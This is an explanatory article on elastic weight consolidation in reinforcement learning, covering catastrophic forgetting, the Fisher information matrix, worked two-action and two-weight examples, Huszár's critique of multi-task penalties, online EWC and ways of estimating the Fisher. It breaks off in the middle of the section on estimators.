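# Elastic weight consolidation and Fisher-information penalties in reinforcement learning

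## Policies, forgetting and the Fisher information

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on a new task without erasing what it learned on earlier ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) and tested it on image classification and Atari games. While the network trains on the new task, EWC penalizes moving each weight (each adjustable number in the network) away from its old value, and the penalty is larger for weights that mattered more to the old task. EWC uses the Fisher information matrix, or Fisher for short, to measure how much each weight mattered. Trust-region methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, use the same matrix to limit the size of each update. Both use the Fisher because it measures how much a model's output probabilities change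 when its weights change slightly.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the joint angles of a robot or the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, is the function that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is usually a neural network with weights $\theta$. Training adjusts the weights to maximize reward over the long run, usually with later rewards discounted. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a final reward of 1.0 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17.

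Many algorithms train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much future reward will follow from a state or an action, and only training needs it: a finished robot controller runs without one. In the basic version that Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, describe, the agent tries an action $a$ in state $s$, the critic puts a value $q(s,a)$ on it, and the actor's weights move in proportion to

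$$q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The second factor is the score, the gradient of the log-probability of an action with respect to the weights. It points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the critic's value scales the step. Practical versions first subtract the state's average value from the critic's value, so that worse-than-average actions become less likely. The Fisher information is computed entirely from scores.

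Algorithms also differ in which experience they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains only on what the current policy has just done. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose, including earlier versions of the current one. Examples are SAC (soft actor-critic) and DQN (the deep Q-network, which has no separate actor and takes the action with the highest estimated value). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training needs less data.

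Off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it. The buffer usually keeps only the most recent steps. When Vernade and colleagues train a simulated running robot with SAC, the buffer holds at most 100,000 steps and each update draws 256 of them. Training lasts a million steps, so by the end the buffer covers only the last tenth of the agent's experience.

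### Why old skills disappear

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new. It happens because all skills share the same weights, and gradient descent on task B moves those weights in the direction that reduces B's loss fastest, with no term for the damage to task A. Training on a mix of examples from both tasks avoids the problem, because the gradient then reflects both. But mixing requires keeping the old data, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the amount of stored data would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

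In supervised learning on a fixed dataset, shuffling keeps all kinds of examples in the training mix. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines which states the agent visits and therefore what data it trains on, so a skill can go unpractised for a long time even though the task never changes. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) split the states of a task into CLOSE states, which the agent meets right away, and FAR states, which it can reach only after mastering the CLOSE ones. They took a robot-arm policy that could already do the last two stages of a four-stage job and trained it on the whole job. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the final stage had fallen to zero. The agent was still learning the early stages, and by the time it got through them it had lost the old skill, which came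 back only slowly.

A toy example from Wołczyk and colleagues shows the mechanism with only two weights. An agent on a line must walk right to fetch an apple (phase 1) and then left to bring it home (phase 2). It observes a single number $o$, which is $-c$ in phase 1 and $+c$ in phase 2, and it moves right with probability $\sigma(w\,o+b)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The agent starts out already trained on phase 2. Suppose an update in phase 1 makes moving right more likely. The gradient of $w\,o+b$ with respect to $(w,b)$ is $(-c,1)$ in phase 1, so a step of size $\eta$ along it raises the sigmoid's input by $\eta(1+c^2)$ in phase 1 and shifts it by $\eta(1-c^2)$ in phase 2. If $c$ is small, the two shifts are nearly equal, so the update also makes the agent more likely to move right in phase 2, when it should move left. At $c=1$ the second shift is zero and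 the update does no harm. This fits the experiments, in which forgetting grew worse as $c$ was made smaller. It also grew worse as the apple was moved further away, since the agent then took longer to reach phase 2 and practice it again.

A replay buffer reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) studied Rainbow, an improved DQN with a replay buffer, trained on one game at a time. On Montezuma's Revenge, a version with an added exploration bonus got stuck at a score of 6,600. The researchers copied the network and let the copy, with its own weights, start every episode from the point where the original had stalled. The copy reached scores of up to 14,500. The original agent's buffer already contained experience from beyond that point, but the agent could not learn from it without playing the earlier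 rooms worse, so exploration was not what held it back. Across the whole Atari suite, the same method applied to plain Rainbow gave a median improvement of 25%, whereas doubling the training time gave 3.3% and doubling the network's capacity gave 7.4%. In Pong, however, training on one stretch of the game mostly improved the value predictions for the others.

A reinforcement learning agent can fall out of practice at avoiding mistakes. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes a toy game in which a player stands on a hill and must not fall off either side. Moving left above a single threshold and right below it solves the game, but a DQN agent still dies periodically. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports something similar for Pong, where the experimenters gave a large negative reward for certain actions they had marked as catastrophic. After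 an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking such an action still varied between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. To test whether the policy's randomness was the cause, the experimenters removed it and, separately, set the learning rate to zero. Only setting the learning rate to zero reduced the rate of catastrophes, which suggests that forgetting was the cause.

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists learning tasks in sequence among the major unsolved problems in machine learning, and notes that no one has yet quantified how forgetting depends on task similarity in reinforcement learning.

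### From KL divergence to the Fisher

To protect an old skill one needs a way of saying how much a change of weights alters behaviour. Distance between weight vectors is a poor guide, since some weights hardly affect the output and others affect it a great deal. The usual measure compares the output distributions directly. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ is

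$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value.

Take a model with weights $\theta$ and move the weights by a small vector $d$. The divergence between the old and new output distributions is the average, over outcomes $x$ drawn from the old model, of $\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta+d}(x)$. Expanding the second logarithm to second order in $d$ gives

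$$\log p_{\theta+d}(x)\approx \log p_\theta(x)+d^\top\nabla\log p_\theta(x)+\tfrac12\,d^\top\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x)\,d .$$

The terms $\log p_\theta(x)$ cancel, and what is left is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+d})\approx -\,d^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\big]-\tfrac12\,d^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x)\big]\,d .$$

Two facts finish the derivation, and an appendix of *Quantum Natural Gradient* (2019) gets both from the observation that probabilities sum to one. Differentiate $\sum_x p_\theta(x)=1$ once. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the result reads $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p_\theta(x)]=0$: the score averages to zero, and the first-order term vanishes. Differentiate again and the result is

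$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x)^\top\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x)\big]=0 .$$

The first of these averages is the Fisher information matrix $F$, the average outer product of the score with itself. So minus the average second derivative equals $F$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+d})\approx\tfrac12\,d^\top F\,d .$$

The error is third order in $d$. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that the same expression holds with the two distributions swapped, so the asymmetry of the KL divergence is negligible for small steps.

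A policy's score depends on the state as well as the action, so $F$ averages over actions drawn from the policy and then over a chosen distribution of states. If that distribution includes only the states the agent currently visits, states it no longer visits contribute nothing to $F$, which then fails to capture the skills at risk of being forgotten.

### A policy with two actions

The smallest possible policy shows all of this in numbers. Let there be one state, two actions and one weight $\theta$, and let the policy take the first action with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$. The score is $1-p$ for the first action and $-p$ for the second. Its average is $p(1-p)-(1-p)p=0$, as it should be. The Fisher is the average square:

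$$F=p\,(1-p)^2+(1-p)\,p^2=p(1-p).$$

At $\theta=0$ the policy is equally likely to take either action, so $p=0.5$ and $F=0.25$. A step of $d=0.2$ raises $p$ to about 0.55. The formula gives a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\times0.25\times0.2^2=0.005$ nats, which matches the exact sum to three decimals.

At $p=0.99$ the Fisher is only 0.0099. The same step of 0.2 now produces a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats, some twenty-five times less, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. So when a policy is almost certain of the right action, a penalty built on the Fisher only weakly penalizes changes to that weight. The quadratic formula is also accurate only for small steps. Moving $\theta$ all the way from 4.6, where $p=0.99$, back to 0 turns a nearly certain choice into a coin toss. The formula gives 0.10 nats for this move, but the true KL divergence is 0.64.

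### When the Fisher is the curvature of the loss

Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify using the Fisher partly by saying that it is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss near a minimum. This equivalence holds only under certain conditions. When it does hold, the Fisher measures how quickly the old task's loss rises as the weights move away from their old values, which is the quantity of interest.

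Suppose first that the loss is the average of $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over a dataset of inputs $x$ and labels $y$. Its second derivative, the Hessian, is the average of $-\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the labels in the data. The Fisher is the average of the same quantity over labels drawn from the model. The two agree when the model's predictions match the labels' actual distribution, but being at a minimum does not guarantee such a match. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) states that, even without such a match, the Fisher equals the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix for the common output types, such as class probabilities with cross-entropy loss. This matrix is the Hessian without the part due to the network function's own curvature. The missing part shrinks as the training errors shrink, and is zero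 if the model fits the data perfectly.

In the two-action policy, the network function has no curvature, so the Fisher and Hessian agree everywhere if the policy learns by imitating recorded actions. They can differ if it learns from reward. Suppose the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The expected reward is then $p$, and the loss, $-p$, has second derivative $-p(1-p)(1-2p)$. At $p=0.5$ this is zero, although the Fisher is 0.25. At $p=0.99$ it is 0.0097, close to the Fisher's 0.0099. But multiplying all rewards by ten makes the curvature ten times larger and leaves the Fisher unchanged, and if both actions give the same reward, the curvature is zero at every $p$. The Fisher of a policy measures how sensitive its behaviour is to the weights, but not whether a change in behaviour reduces the reward.

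With more than one weight, the entries off the diagonal start to matter. In phase 2 of the apple task the Fisher for $(w,b)$ is

$$F=p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}c^2 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Lowering $w$ by $\delta$ and raising $b$ by $c\,\delta$ makes $d^\top F d$ exactly zero, because the policy in phase 2 does not change. In phase 1 the same move raises the sigmoid's input by $2c\,\delta$, which is the improvement the agent needs. The agent can therefore learn the new skill harmlessly, but this is visible only in the full matrix. The diagonal treats the two changes as separate, which gives a KL divergence of $p(1-p)\,c^2\delta^2$ instead of zero. EWC nevertheless keeps only the diagonal because the full matrix is so large. For a network with a million weights, the Fisher matrix has a trillion entries, of which a million lie on the diagonal.

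## How elastic weight consolidation builds its penalty

If task A's data were still available, a network could learn task B without forgetting A by minimizing the sum of the two losses. EWC minimizes an estimate of that sum. At the end of training on A, it replaces A's loss with a quadratic function of the weights, which requires storing two numbers per weight and none of A's data. It then trains on B's loss plus this quadratic. Kirkpatrick and colleagues name two predecessors to this approach, both of which had worked only on small models: a 2002 method that fed random inputs to a network to map its error surface, and an algorithm called ELLA, which has to invert a matrix with one row for every weight.

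### From Bayes' rule to a quadratic

The derivation treats the weights as an unknown quantity about which the data provide evidence. Before any data there is a prior distribution $p(\theta)$, and after a dataset $D$ there is a posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$. Training looks for the weights where the posterior is highest. If the datasets of tasks A and B are independent once the weights are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

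$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(D_A\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)-\log p(D_A,D_B).$$

The second and third terms on the right add up, apart from a constant, to the log-posterior after task A alone. So

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B\mid D_A).$$

The first term is minus the loss on task B, the middle term contains everything task A contributes, and the last term does not depend on $\theta$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote the last term as $\log p(D_B)$. Huszár (2017) corrects this slip in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, because the datasets are independent only when the weights are known, so observing A's data changes the probability of B's. The slip does not affect the algorithm because the term is constant in $\theta$.

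No usable formula exists for the posterior of a neural network. Laplace's method replaces it with a Gaussian around its peak. Let $\theta^*_A$ be the weights at the end of training on A, and suppose that training really did reach a minimum of $-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)$. The gradient is zero there, so the expansion to second order has no linear term:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*_A)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*_A)+\text{constant},$$

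where $H$ is the Hessian at $\theta^*_A$. This describes a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*_A$ and precision $H$ (precision is the inverse of variance). Where the precision is high, task A's data leave little doubt about what the weight should be.

EWC puts the Fisher in the Hessian's place. For a network that predicts task A almost perfectly, as Huszár writes, $H$ is roughly $N_A F$ plus a term from the prior, where $N_A$ is the number of examples in A's dataset. EWC drops the prior, keeps only the diagonal of $F$, and replaces $N_A$ with an adjustable penalty strength $\lambda$. The result is the EWC loss:

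$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2 .$$

The stored weights $\theta^*_A$ are the anchor.

The derivation sets $\lambda$ to $N_A$ if $\mathcal L_B$ is a sum over B's examples. If $\mathcal L_B$ is an average, as in most training code, $\lambda$ is $N_A/N_B$, which is 1 for datasets of equal size. Huszár gives a reason to adjust it anyway, which is that Laplace's Gaussian tends to be narrower than the true posterior when data is limited. That would favor a $\lambda$ below the theoretical value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues searched for a value that worked and used 400 for their Atari agents. The theory gives no value to compare with 400, because the loss of those agents is not a log-probability.

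The same penalty also follows from an argument without Bayes' rule, which Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, sets out. Suppose the aim is to keep the loss on every old example where it was. If $g_n$ is the gradient of the loss on example $n$, a small weight change $d$ alters that loss by about $g_n^\top d$. Squaring these changes and averaging them over the $N$ old examples gives

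$$d^\top\Big(\frac1N\sum_n g_n g_n^\top\Big)d ,$$

and the matrix in the middle is the empirical Fisher, the version computed from observed labels. Written this way, the penalty has a visible weakness. An example that the model fits well has a small gradient and so contributes almost nothing, although later training can still spoil it. For the two-action policy of the previous section, a recorded first action contributes 0.25 to this average when $p=0.5$ and only 0.0001 when $p=0.99$. How far this matters for a given EWC implementation depends on which Fisher it uses, and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that the original paper does not explain how to compute it.

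### Springs and synapses

Differentiating the EWC loss gives the force on each weight:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_B}{\partial\theta_i}+\lambda F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}).$$

The second term has the form of Hooke's law for a spring with stiffness $\lambda F_i$, whose pull is proportional to the displacement. DeepMind's blog post *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* explains that the word "elastic" comes from this picture. Even a weight with a stiff spring still moves if the gradient from task B is large enough, and it comes to rest where the two forces cancel.

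One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ looks like this:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda F_i)\,\theta_i+\eta\lambda F_i\,\theta^*_{A,i}-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L_B}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

As long as $\eta\lambda F_i$ is below 1, the first two terms are a weighted average of the current weight and the old one. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that this interpolation is what makes quadratic penalties work. If $\eta\lambda F_i$ exceeds 2, each step carries the weight past its old value and leaves it farther away than before. With plain gradient descent, a single weight with a very large Fisher value therefore limits the learning rate or the penalty strength for the whole network.

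A good solution for B is not guaranteed to lie near $\theta^*_A$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect one to because large networks have many more weights than they need, so many different settings perform equally well, and one that solves B is likely to be close to the old solution. This is a plausibility argument, and it gets weaker as more tasks use up the spare weights.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also drew on neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its excitatory synapses strengthen, and the dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which these synapses sit, grow larger. The enlarged spines persist while the animal learns other things, and when experimenters selectively erased them, the mouse lost the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain protects old knowledge by making particular synapses less changeable, and they designed EWC to do something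 similar. They also note that EWC stores three numbers per connection (the current weight, the anchor and the Fisher value), and that biological synapses also seem to store more than one piece of information. The analogy is loose, because nothing in the mouse experiments suggests that synapses compute a Fisher matrix, and EWC's derivation doesn't depend on those experiments.

EWC was attractive in practice because it requires little computation. Computing the diagonal Fisher takes only first derivatives, which ordinary backpropagation supplies, and the time this takes grows linearly with the number of weights and the number of training examples. During training on B, the penalty adds a few arithmetic operations per weight.

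### An example with two weights

Let a model have two weights. Task A has its optimum at $(1,1)$, and its Fisher values are 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, so its loss is

$$\mathcal L_A=\tfrac12\big[10\,(\theta_1-1)^2+0.1\,(\theta_2-1)^2\big].$$

After learning task A, the model has parameters $(1,1)$. It now trains on task B with $\lambda=1$, where task B's loss is half the squared distance from the parameters to $(0,3)$.

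Each weight settles at an average of its two optima, weighted by curvature. For the first weight that is $(10\times1+1\times0)/11\approx0.91$, and for the second it is $(0.1\times1+1\times3)/1.1\approx2.82$. The first weight, which matters for A, barely moves, while the second moves nearly all the way to B's optimum. A uniform penalty applies the same stiffness to both weights. The natural choice of strength here is 5.05, the average of the two Fisher values, but the table also includes the best uniform strength, about 2.08.

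| Penalty | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 3) | 5.20 | 0 | 5.20 |
| Uniform, strength 5.05 | (0.83, 1.33) | 0.14 | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| Uniform, strength 2.08 | (0.68, 1.65) | 0.55 | 1.14 | 1.69 |
| EWC, $\lambda=1$ | (0.91, 2.82) | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

With the uniform penalty at 5.05, the model performs slightly better on A than with EWC, but its loss on B is four times as high because the penalty unnecessarily restricts the second weight.

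EWC's sum of 0.64 is the lowest that any choice of weights can give. This is because A's loss in this example is exactly quadratic and separable, meaning that each weight contributes its own term and no term contains the product of the two. The penalty therefore equals A's loss exactly, and training on B plus the penalty is the same as training on both tasks together. B's loss has the same form, which makes the arithmetic easy to do by hand, but EWC uses B's real loss and would be just as exact if that loss were more complicated. The penalty strength also has to be right. The sum rises to 1.04 with $\lambda=10$ and to 1.57 with $\lambda=0.1$.

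The outcome changes considerably when task A's loss is not separable. Suppose that it depends only on the sum of the weights, with loss $\tfrac52(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2$. The old solution is still $(1,1)$, but now every point on the line $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$ solves A perfectly. The lowest combined loss on A and B is 0.23, at about $(-0.45,\,2.55)$. The diagonal of A's Hessian is $(5,5)$, so EWC penalizes changes to both weights equally, even changes along the line that leave A's loss unchanged. It ends at $(0.83,\,1.33)$ with a combined loss of 1.81, not much better than the 2.5 reached with no penalty. The apple task in the previous section had the same structure.

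Real losses are not quadratic either, so the penalty becomes less reliable the further B drags the weights from the anchor.

### Permuted digits

In their first experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues made the comparison in the table with a real network. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, and created each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image with the same random permutation. Every task was therefore as hard as the original but needed a different solution. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units and trained on three such datasets in turn, making 20 passes through each without returning to earlier ones.

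Under plain gradient descent, error on the first task rose steeply as soon as training on the second began. A uniform quadratic penalty reduced forgetting a lot but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. Over a longer sequence of tasks, error grew only modestly with EWC, but grew more with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. Earlier methods had worked for at most two permutations on this benchmark.

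The researchers also measured how much the Fisher matrices of different tasks overlapped. When two tasks differed only in a shuffled 8-by-8-pixel square at the centre of the image, the network used much the same weights for both, in every layer. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, it used different weights for each task in the early layers but still shared weights near the output. The new task therefore used spare weights where separate ones were necessary, as the argument from surplus weights predicts.

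Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) replaced EWC's diagonal approximation with a Kronecker-factored one. It stores a compressed block of the curvature matrix for each layer, so it captures interactions between weights in the same layer. Their network stayed above 90% accuracy over a sequence of 50 permuted MNIST tasks, well ahead of related methods.

### A third task

For two tasks, EWC is Laplace's method with a diagonal matrix and an adjustable penalty strength. The right penalty is less clear when there is a third task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that EWC could keep the weights close to the solutions of the first two tasks, A and B, with either two penalties or one, since the sum of two quadratics is also quadratic. In their description, each finished task adds a penalty anchored at the weights the network had when that task ended.

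Huszár objected that this counts the early tasks twice. The network learned B while a penalty pulled it towards A's solution, so the weights $\theta^*_B$ at the end of B are already a compromise between the two tasks. A penalty around $\theta^*_B$ therefore protects A as well, and a further penalty around $\theta^*_A$ protects A again.

To find the right penalty, Huszár applied Laplace's method a second time. Before task C begins, the best available stand-in for the posterior over A and B is the function the network has just minimized, B's loss plus the penalty for A. Expand that function around its minimum, $\theta^*_B$. B's loss contributes curvature $\lambda_BF_{B}$. The penalty for A, being quadratic, has the same curvature everywhere and contributes $\lambda_AF_{A}$. The result is one penalty at the latest anchor:

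$$\frac12\sum_i\big(\lambda_AF_{A,i}+\lambda_BF_{B,i}\big)\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{B,i})^2 .$$

Two separate penalties add up to a single penalty centred on the Fisher-weighted average of the two anchors. Huszár's penalty has the same curvature but is centred on the latest anchor alone.

A model with one weight shows the difference between keeping a separate penalty for each old task and summing the Fishers in a single penalty anchored at the latest weights. Let the loss for task A have its minimum at 0 and the loss for task B at 2, both with curvature 1, so that their sum has its minimum at 1. Training on A leaves the weight at 0. Training on B with the penalty for A then minimizes $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2+\tfrac12\theta^2$, which moves the weight to 1. When training on task C begins, the separate penalties are anchored at 0 and 1, so together they pull the weight towards 0.5. The single penalty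 pulls it towards 1 with curvature 2, which matches the sum of the two old losses up to a constant.

If C also has curvature 1 and its optimum is at 4, the best weight for all three tasks is 2. Huszár's penalty gives this value, but separate penalties give 1.67, because A's optimum counts 1.5 times in their average and B's only 0.5 times, when each should count once.

Huszár concedes that tuning can hide the bias, because a larger $\lambda$ for later tasks counteracts it. In the example, strengths of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B bring the centre back to exactly 1, but after learning B the network is at 1.33 instead of the joint optimum. Someone who tunes the penalty strengths may therefore never notice that the centres are wrong.

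He also derived a version that keeps one penalty per task but corrects the centres. In the example, the corrected centre for B is 2, B's own optimum without A's influence. This version uses more memory, but it lets the learner return to an old dataset by dropping that dataset's penalty, training on the data again and storing a new penalty.

PNAS, which had published the EWC paper, printed Huszár's objection in 2018 with a reply from the EWC team, who defended their penalty as empirically valid. Huszár is right about the mathematics, at least when the losses are quadratic and training runs to the minimum. Neural network training meets neither condition. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) note in *Progress & Compress* that the Fisher is local, so every old Fisher should be recomputed at the new weights after the anchor moves, which is impossible without the old data. They also warn that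 a network may leave a hard task before reaching the optimum, so the latest anchor may not be the compromise between tasks that the argument assumes. Performance on task A then suffers, because no other penalty holds the weights near A's solution.

Their experiments support the worry only in part. In a small, deliberately untuned network trained on five permuted-MNIST tasks, separate penalties preserved the first task better. Over a sequence of 50 alphabets, retention of the first one did not differ significantly between the two versions. But double counting would also produce better retention of the first task, so the small-network experiment shows which tasks each version favours, not who was right. Separate penalties have remained in use. *Three types of incremental learning*, a comparison of continual-learning methods, defines EWC with one penalty for every earlier context.

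### Online EWC

Schwarz and colleagues adopted the single penalty and added a decay factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1. They call the result online EWC. While learning task $k$, the network minimizes

$$\mathcal L_k(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\gamma F^*_{k-1,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{k-1,i})^2 ,$$

and when the task is over, the running Fisher takes in the new one:

$$F^*_k=\gamma F^*_{k-1}+F_k .$$

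The anchor moves to the newest weights, and the old anchor and the separate old Fishers can go.

The decay factor $\gamma$ is included because a network has limited capacity. Without it, the penalty gets stiffer with every task until the network can learn nothing new. In the sequence of 50 alphabets, $\gamma$ was 0.95, so by the last alphabet the first one's Fisher had shrunk to about 8% of its original value. If all tasks have Fishers of similar size, the total stiffness at that point is about 17 times that of a single task, compared with 49 times for a plain sum. Decay also means that old tasks gradually lose protection. Schwarz and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since gradual forgetting makes room for new tasks and can be tuned through one number. But it is an advantage mostly when old tasks recur, and a liability when the agent has to keep a skill it will rarely practise.

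Online EWC requires a signal when the task changes, but the signal doesn't have to identify the new task, because the method handles a repeated task like any other. In reinforcement learning, a shift in the reward statistics could serve as this signal.

Online EWC also saves memory. For the 50 alphabets, Schwarz and colleagues count 11.1 million parameters for EWC with separate penalties and 446,000 for online EWC, with a network of 217,000 weights. This comparison slightly overstates the online version's advantage because, as they acknowledge, the separate penalties can also be combined into one quadratic, with one centre and one stiffness per weight. A careful implementation of the original EWC therefore need not use more memory as the number of tasks grows.

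The online EWC update rule also follows from variational continual learning, another Bayesian approach, which fits a Gaussian to the whole posterior instead of expanding around its peak. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* shows that changing the weight of the likelihood in this method produces a family of algorithms with online EWC as a limiting case.

In online EWC, Schwarz and colleagues also normalize each task's Fisher before adding it to the sum in the update rule, so that only the relative importance of the weights within a task counts. The size of the Fisher depends on how random a policy is, so the raw sum would protect some tasks far more than others regardless of their importance. They attribute this to more deterministic policies having larger Fishers. That is true of a policy that draws its action from a Gaussian, as many robot controllers do, because the Fisher for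 the mean is $1/\sigma^2$, so halving the spread $\sigma$ quadruples it. But the Fisher of the two-action policy shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. Without normalization, a task that such a policy has mastered could end up with less protection than one on which it still acts almost at random.

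## Ways of estimating the Fisher matrix and their errors

The EWC penalty needs one number per weight, the diagonal entry $F_i$, and the definition of that number contains two averages. Write $s_i(x,y)$ for the derivative of $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ with respect to weight $i$, evaluated at the anchor. Then

$$F_i=\mathbb E_{x}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s_i(x,y)^2\big].$$

The outer average runs over the old task's inputs $x$, and the inner one over outputs $y$ drawn from the model itself. For a policy, the inputs are states and the outputs are actions. EWC implementations approximate these averages in different ways, and papers rarely mention which approximation they use. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, Gido van de Ven compares five variants from the literature and public code.

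### Five estimators

The exact estimator goes through all $N$ training inputs and, for each one, sums over every possible output:

$$F_i^{\text{exact}}=\frac1N\sum_{x}\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,s_i(x,y)^2 .$$

Summing over every class for every input takes a separate gradient for each input-class pair. An Atari agent with the full set of 18 actions would need 18 gradients per state. A Gaussian policy has infinitely many actions, but its average over actions has a closed form. To save time, one can keep the full sum over classes but use only a random subset of $n$ inputs. Van de Ven tested $n=500$ and knew of only one earlier study that had used this method.

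Another saving is to keep all the inputs but draw a single label $\hat y$ for each from the model's own predictions:

$$F_i^{\text{sampled}}=\frac1N\sum_{x}s_i(x,\hat y)^2,\qquad \hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x).$$

This estimate is correct on average but can be noisy when the model is confident. The two-action policy from the first section has a Fisher information of 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. A draw of the first action contributes 0.0001 to the estimate, and a draw of the second contributes 0.98. A sample of 100 actions has a 37% chance of missing the second action entirely, in which case the estimate is about a hundred times too low.

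The empirical Fisher uses the label $y_n$ recorded in the data:

$$F_i^{\text{empirical}}=\frac1N\sum_{n}s_i(x_n,y_n)^2 .$$

The empirical Fisher looks like the sampled version, but Kunstner and colleagues stress that it is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher, since the recorded labels do not come from the model. In linear regression, for example, if the model predicts $f=\theta^\top x$ with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the score is $(y-f)\,x$. Averaged over the model's outputs, $(y-f)^2$ is 1, so each example contributes $xx^\top$ to the Fisher, which is also its exact contribution to the curvature of the loss. In the empirical Fisher it contributes $(y-f)^2xx^\top$. An example that the line misses by 3 therefore gets nine times the weight of one that it misses by 1, although the two may contribute equally to the curvature.

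Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher is close to the Fisher at a good optimum only under strong conditions that practical training is unlikely to meet. Defenders of the empirical Fisher expect the two matrices to be close there because the model's predictions approach the true label distribution. Kunstner and colleagues also reject a second defence, that the empirical Fisher is a generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. It can be written in that form by splitting the loss in an unusual place, but the matrix is then no longer guaranteed to approximate the Hessian. Martens also considers the empirical Fisher much less useful than the Fisher as a measure of curvature.

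In reinforcement learning, the distinction depends on where the actions came from. If the current policy chose them, they are samples from the model, and the "empirical" formula gives the sampled estimator. But a replay buffer also holds actions from older policies and random exploratory actions. In the two-action example, an exploratory action to which the policy now gives a probability of 0.01 contributes 0.98, almost ten thousand times as much as the preferred action, so a few such actions could supply most of the estimate. Wiest measured the same effect with wrong labels in a small two-class network. With 5% of the training labels flipped, the flipped examples supplied 78% of the empirical Fisher's trace (the sum of its diagonal).

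The last estimator probably owes its existence to a feature of PyTorch, the standard deep learning library. PyTorch normally returns one combined gradient for a whole mini-batch and not the gradients of the individual examples. Several implementations simply square the combined gradient:

$$F_i^{\text{batched}}=\frac1M\sum_{\mathcal B}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal B}s_i(x,y)\Big)^2,$$

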